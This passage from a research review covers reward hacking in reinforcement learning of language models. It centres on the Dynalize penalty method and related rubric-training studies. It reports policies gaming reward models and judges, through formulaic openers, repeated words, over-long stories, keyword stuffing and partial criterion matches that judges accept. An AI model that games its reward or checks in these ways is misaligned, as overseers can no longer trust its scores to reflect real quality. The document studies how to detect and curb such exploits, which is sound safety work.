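where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the judge finds fault $j$ in the response and 0 if not. Baldo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of half a point means that a rater would pick the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time. Four faults cost two points, which cancels a lead worth 88%. The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the penalties keep their size relative to the reward.

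### Results against the reward model alone

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In clinical counselling, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on people's preferences between stories.

The policies were tested on two outside benchmarks. MindEval simulates counselling conversations and scores them from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100. Both use language models as judges.

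| Training reward | MindEval, best checkpoint | MindEval, step 200 | EQ-Bench, best checkpoint | EQ-Bench, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. Quality also fell under Dynalize after the best checkpoint, but by less than half as much. Baldo and colleagues report only one run for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

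GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. To check, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rescore the counselling conversations. In the last 50 steps, Dynalize led by 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges and by 0.45 with GLM 5.2, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the lead.

A bigger concern is that the benchmark and the penalties partly measure the same thing. One of MindEval's five criteria is whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrasing, and many of the penalties also target formulaic phrasing. Dynalize led by 1.14 points on that criterion and by 0.19 to 0.35 on the other four, so that criterion accounts for half of the overall lead.

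Early stopping would also have achieved much of the gain in counselling. The best checkpoint trained on the reward model alone scored 3.69, while Dynalize averaged 3.84 over its last 50 steps. The difference in clinical accuracy was only 0.07. Dynalize was not compared with a length penalty, a bounded reward or a stronger KL penalty.

### Habits that spread

Without penalties, some habits became very common. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%, even though the reward model did not score the reasoning.

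Under Dynalize, "Okay" spread as an opener in the same way until step 47, when a penalty naming such openers joined the list. One reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, but the judge sees only one reply and its conversation, so the penalty has to discourage the habit everywhere. The fix may also be incomplete, since one sample reply from the end of Dynalize training opens with "Got it.", which is much the same habit.

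Training on whole conversations did not help the reward model detect such repetition. Baldo and colleagues let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model's input included the earlier replies. Quality still rose and then fell with the reward model alone, but it stayed high with Dynalize.

A penalty has to be added while some responses still lack the fault it targets. If all 16 responses to a prompt share the fault, the penalty lowers every reward by 0.5, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels the reduction. A penalty on "galactic" would have done little once nearly every story contained the word.

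Some of the penalties act as length penalties, but nobody had to design them in advance. In creative writing, a penalty for stories that ran far beyond 2,000 words was added at step 25, later removed, and added again at step 45. Removing a penalty as soon as the fault disappears may therefore be too soon.

Like the coefficient of a length penalty, the fixed deduction of 0.5 is not based on how much the reward model overrates the fault. Overlapping penalties make this problem worse. Despite the check for duplicates, at least four of the 20 counselling penalties apply to explaining why an exercise works. If all four were active, a response could lose two points for one explanation, even if the patient would have found it useful.

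### The retraining test

A list of discovered exploits, with examples of each, seems useful for correcting the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tried this in the counselling task. They built new preference pairs from responses to the same prompt. The preferred response triggered no penalties and scored above the 75th percentile on the old reward model, while the other triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so.

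The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, against 78.48% for the old one. During training on the new model alone, the policy's reward score kept rising while its MindEval score rose and then fell, as before. Adding Dynalize to the new reward model again gave a better policy.

Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy is likely to find other exploits even after developers correct specific biases. They describe the 15 penalties from the new run as "mostly different" from the original 20, but at least seven have a close counterpart on the old list. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists under the same name. Both lists also include penalties for restating the patient's words before a question, offering a menu of possible answers, and explaining the clinical rationale at length. The retraining therefore seems to have left some of its target biases in place, so bias substitution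 is only part of the explanation.

One of the new exploits may be a side effect of the retraining. The policy sometimes closed a conversation with a reply as short as "Night." Most of the original penalties punish added text, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to prefer very short replies.

The new pairs were also weak training data for correcting the old reward model. Their labels came from that model's scores and the judge's verdicts, not from people. Because the preferred responses already had high scores, the old model probably ranked many of the pairs correctly, and training on such pairs changes it little. Pairs in which it had scored the faulty response higher would have corrected it more directly. The laboratory that reported quick repairs with small sets of pairs had built each set around a single exploit.

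Baldo and colleagues also ran only one round, whereas the simulated refreshes with new labels kept improving for about three rounds. Their test is a good reason to doubt that a single retraining on automatically labelled pairs will fix a reward model, but it is much weaker evidence about repeated refreshes with human labels.

### What the list can miss

Dynalize acts only on exploits already visible in the policy's responses, and it examines a small sample of those responses. If a fault affects 10% of responses and is spread evenly over prompts, it has about an 84% chance of appearing for at least two prompts in a sample of 32. At 1%, the chance is about 4%. A fault in one response per thousand has only about a 2% chance of appearing for at least two prompts in any one sample during a 200-step run. The method therefore suits common habits of style, but it would probably miss dangerous medical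 advice that the policy gives only rarely.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair weaknesses in a scoring rubric before policy training begins. This could complement a method that responds to exploits as they appear.

Dynalize needs no human labels during training, but the judging takes a lot of compute. The judge is as large as the policy, and a 200-step run with 512 responses per step calls it about 102,000 times. The same run calls the model that writes the penalties about 40 times.

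### How policies exploit judges and rubrics

The policy can also exploit the judge. The best evidence comes from rubric training, where the reward is the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that the judge marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with a weak judge and with a strong one. At each checkpoint, they measured how many of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models.

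| Training judge | Rejected, medical | Rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points the answer never stated, or accepted answers that matched the general topic but not the specific claim. A penalty judge could make the opposite mistake and miss a fault because the policy has reworded it.

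A better judge cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% checked correctness or penalised unwanted content. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also reports that initial rubrics do not adequately cover undesirable qualities.

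This supports Dynalize's choice to leave quality, which is hard to write down, to the reward model and to use written criteria only for faults. But a fault that the penalty writer doesn't recognise is never added to the list of criteria.

A 200-step run can also be too short for an exploit to emerge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. A 4-billion-parameter policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation generally started sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. In three of those six settings, it started after step 200, although a step is not the same amount of training in the two studies.

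### Does the list have to keep changing?

Dynalize's gains could come from updating the list throughout training or just from having a good list. Training a new policy with the final list from the start would help distinguish these explanations, but Baldo and colleagues did not do this.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control for rubrics in *AMARIS*. Their system revises the rubric during training, using a record of earlier problems and edits. They compared it, on a 7-billion-parameter policy, with freezing the first or the final rubric for a whole run.

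| Rubric | GPQA-Diamond (science) | HealthBench (medicine) | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rubric, frozen | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Final rubric, frozen | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Revised during training | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Most of the gain came from having a better rubric. The timing of revisions mattered little, with six of seven benchmark scores differing by at most 0.7 points between revising every step and revising every eight steps. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues for revisions within every training step, but these results suggest that such frequent revision is often unnecessary. If the same holds for Dynalize, a developer could find penalties in one run and apply them from the first step of the next, before the habits spread.

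A frozen list would still miss new exploits, and old ones can return. In Wu and colleagues' runs, keyword stuffing became less common, then increased again later in training. Revising the rubric in the background added about 5% to training time, compared with 92% when training waited for each revision. But the revisions used about 2.7 million tokens per step either way.

An earlier research assistant, *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), had benefited modestly from changing the criteria during training. A language model wrote new criteria by comparing the policy's latest answers. Some of these penalised exploits, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate. Removing the new criteria lowered average performance by up to two points.

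Another option, which needs no extra judge calls, is to vary which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter policy on science questions, scores from a stronger judge fell from similar peaks by 21.5 points under ordinary training, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50% dropout. It is not surprising that dropout only slowed the decline, because it adds no information about what the rubric gets wrong, and over many steps each criterion still pulls the policy in the same direction.

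Developers can also adjust the size of a penalty during training. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identifies features of a reconstructed reward that are unusually active in known examples of exploitation. In one version of the method, the penalty on those features grows while their average contribution to the reward is above a set limit and shrinks while it is below. Developers then don't have to choose a fixed penalty such as Dynalize's 0.5, but they need examples of exploitation at the outset. Dynalize could supply those examples, though nobody has tested the combination.
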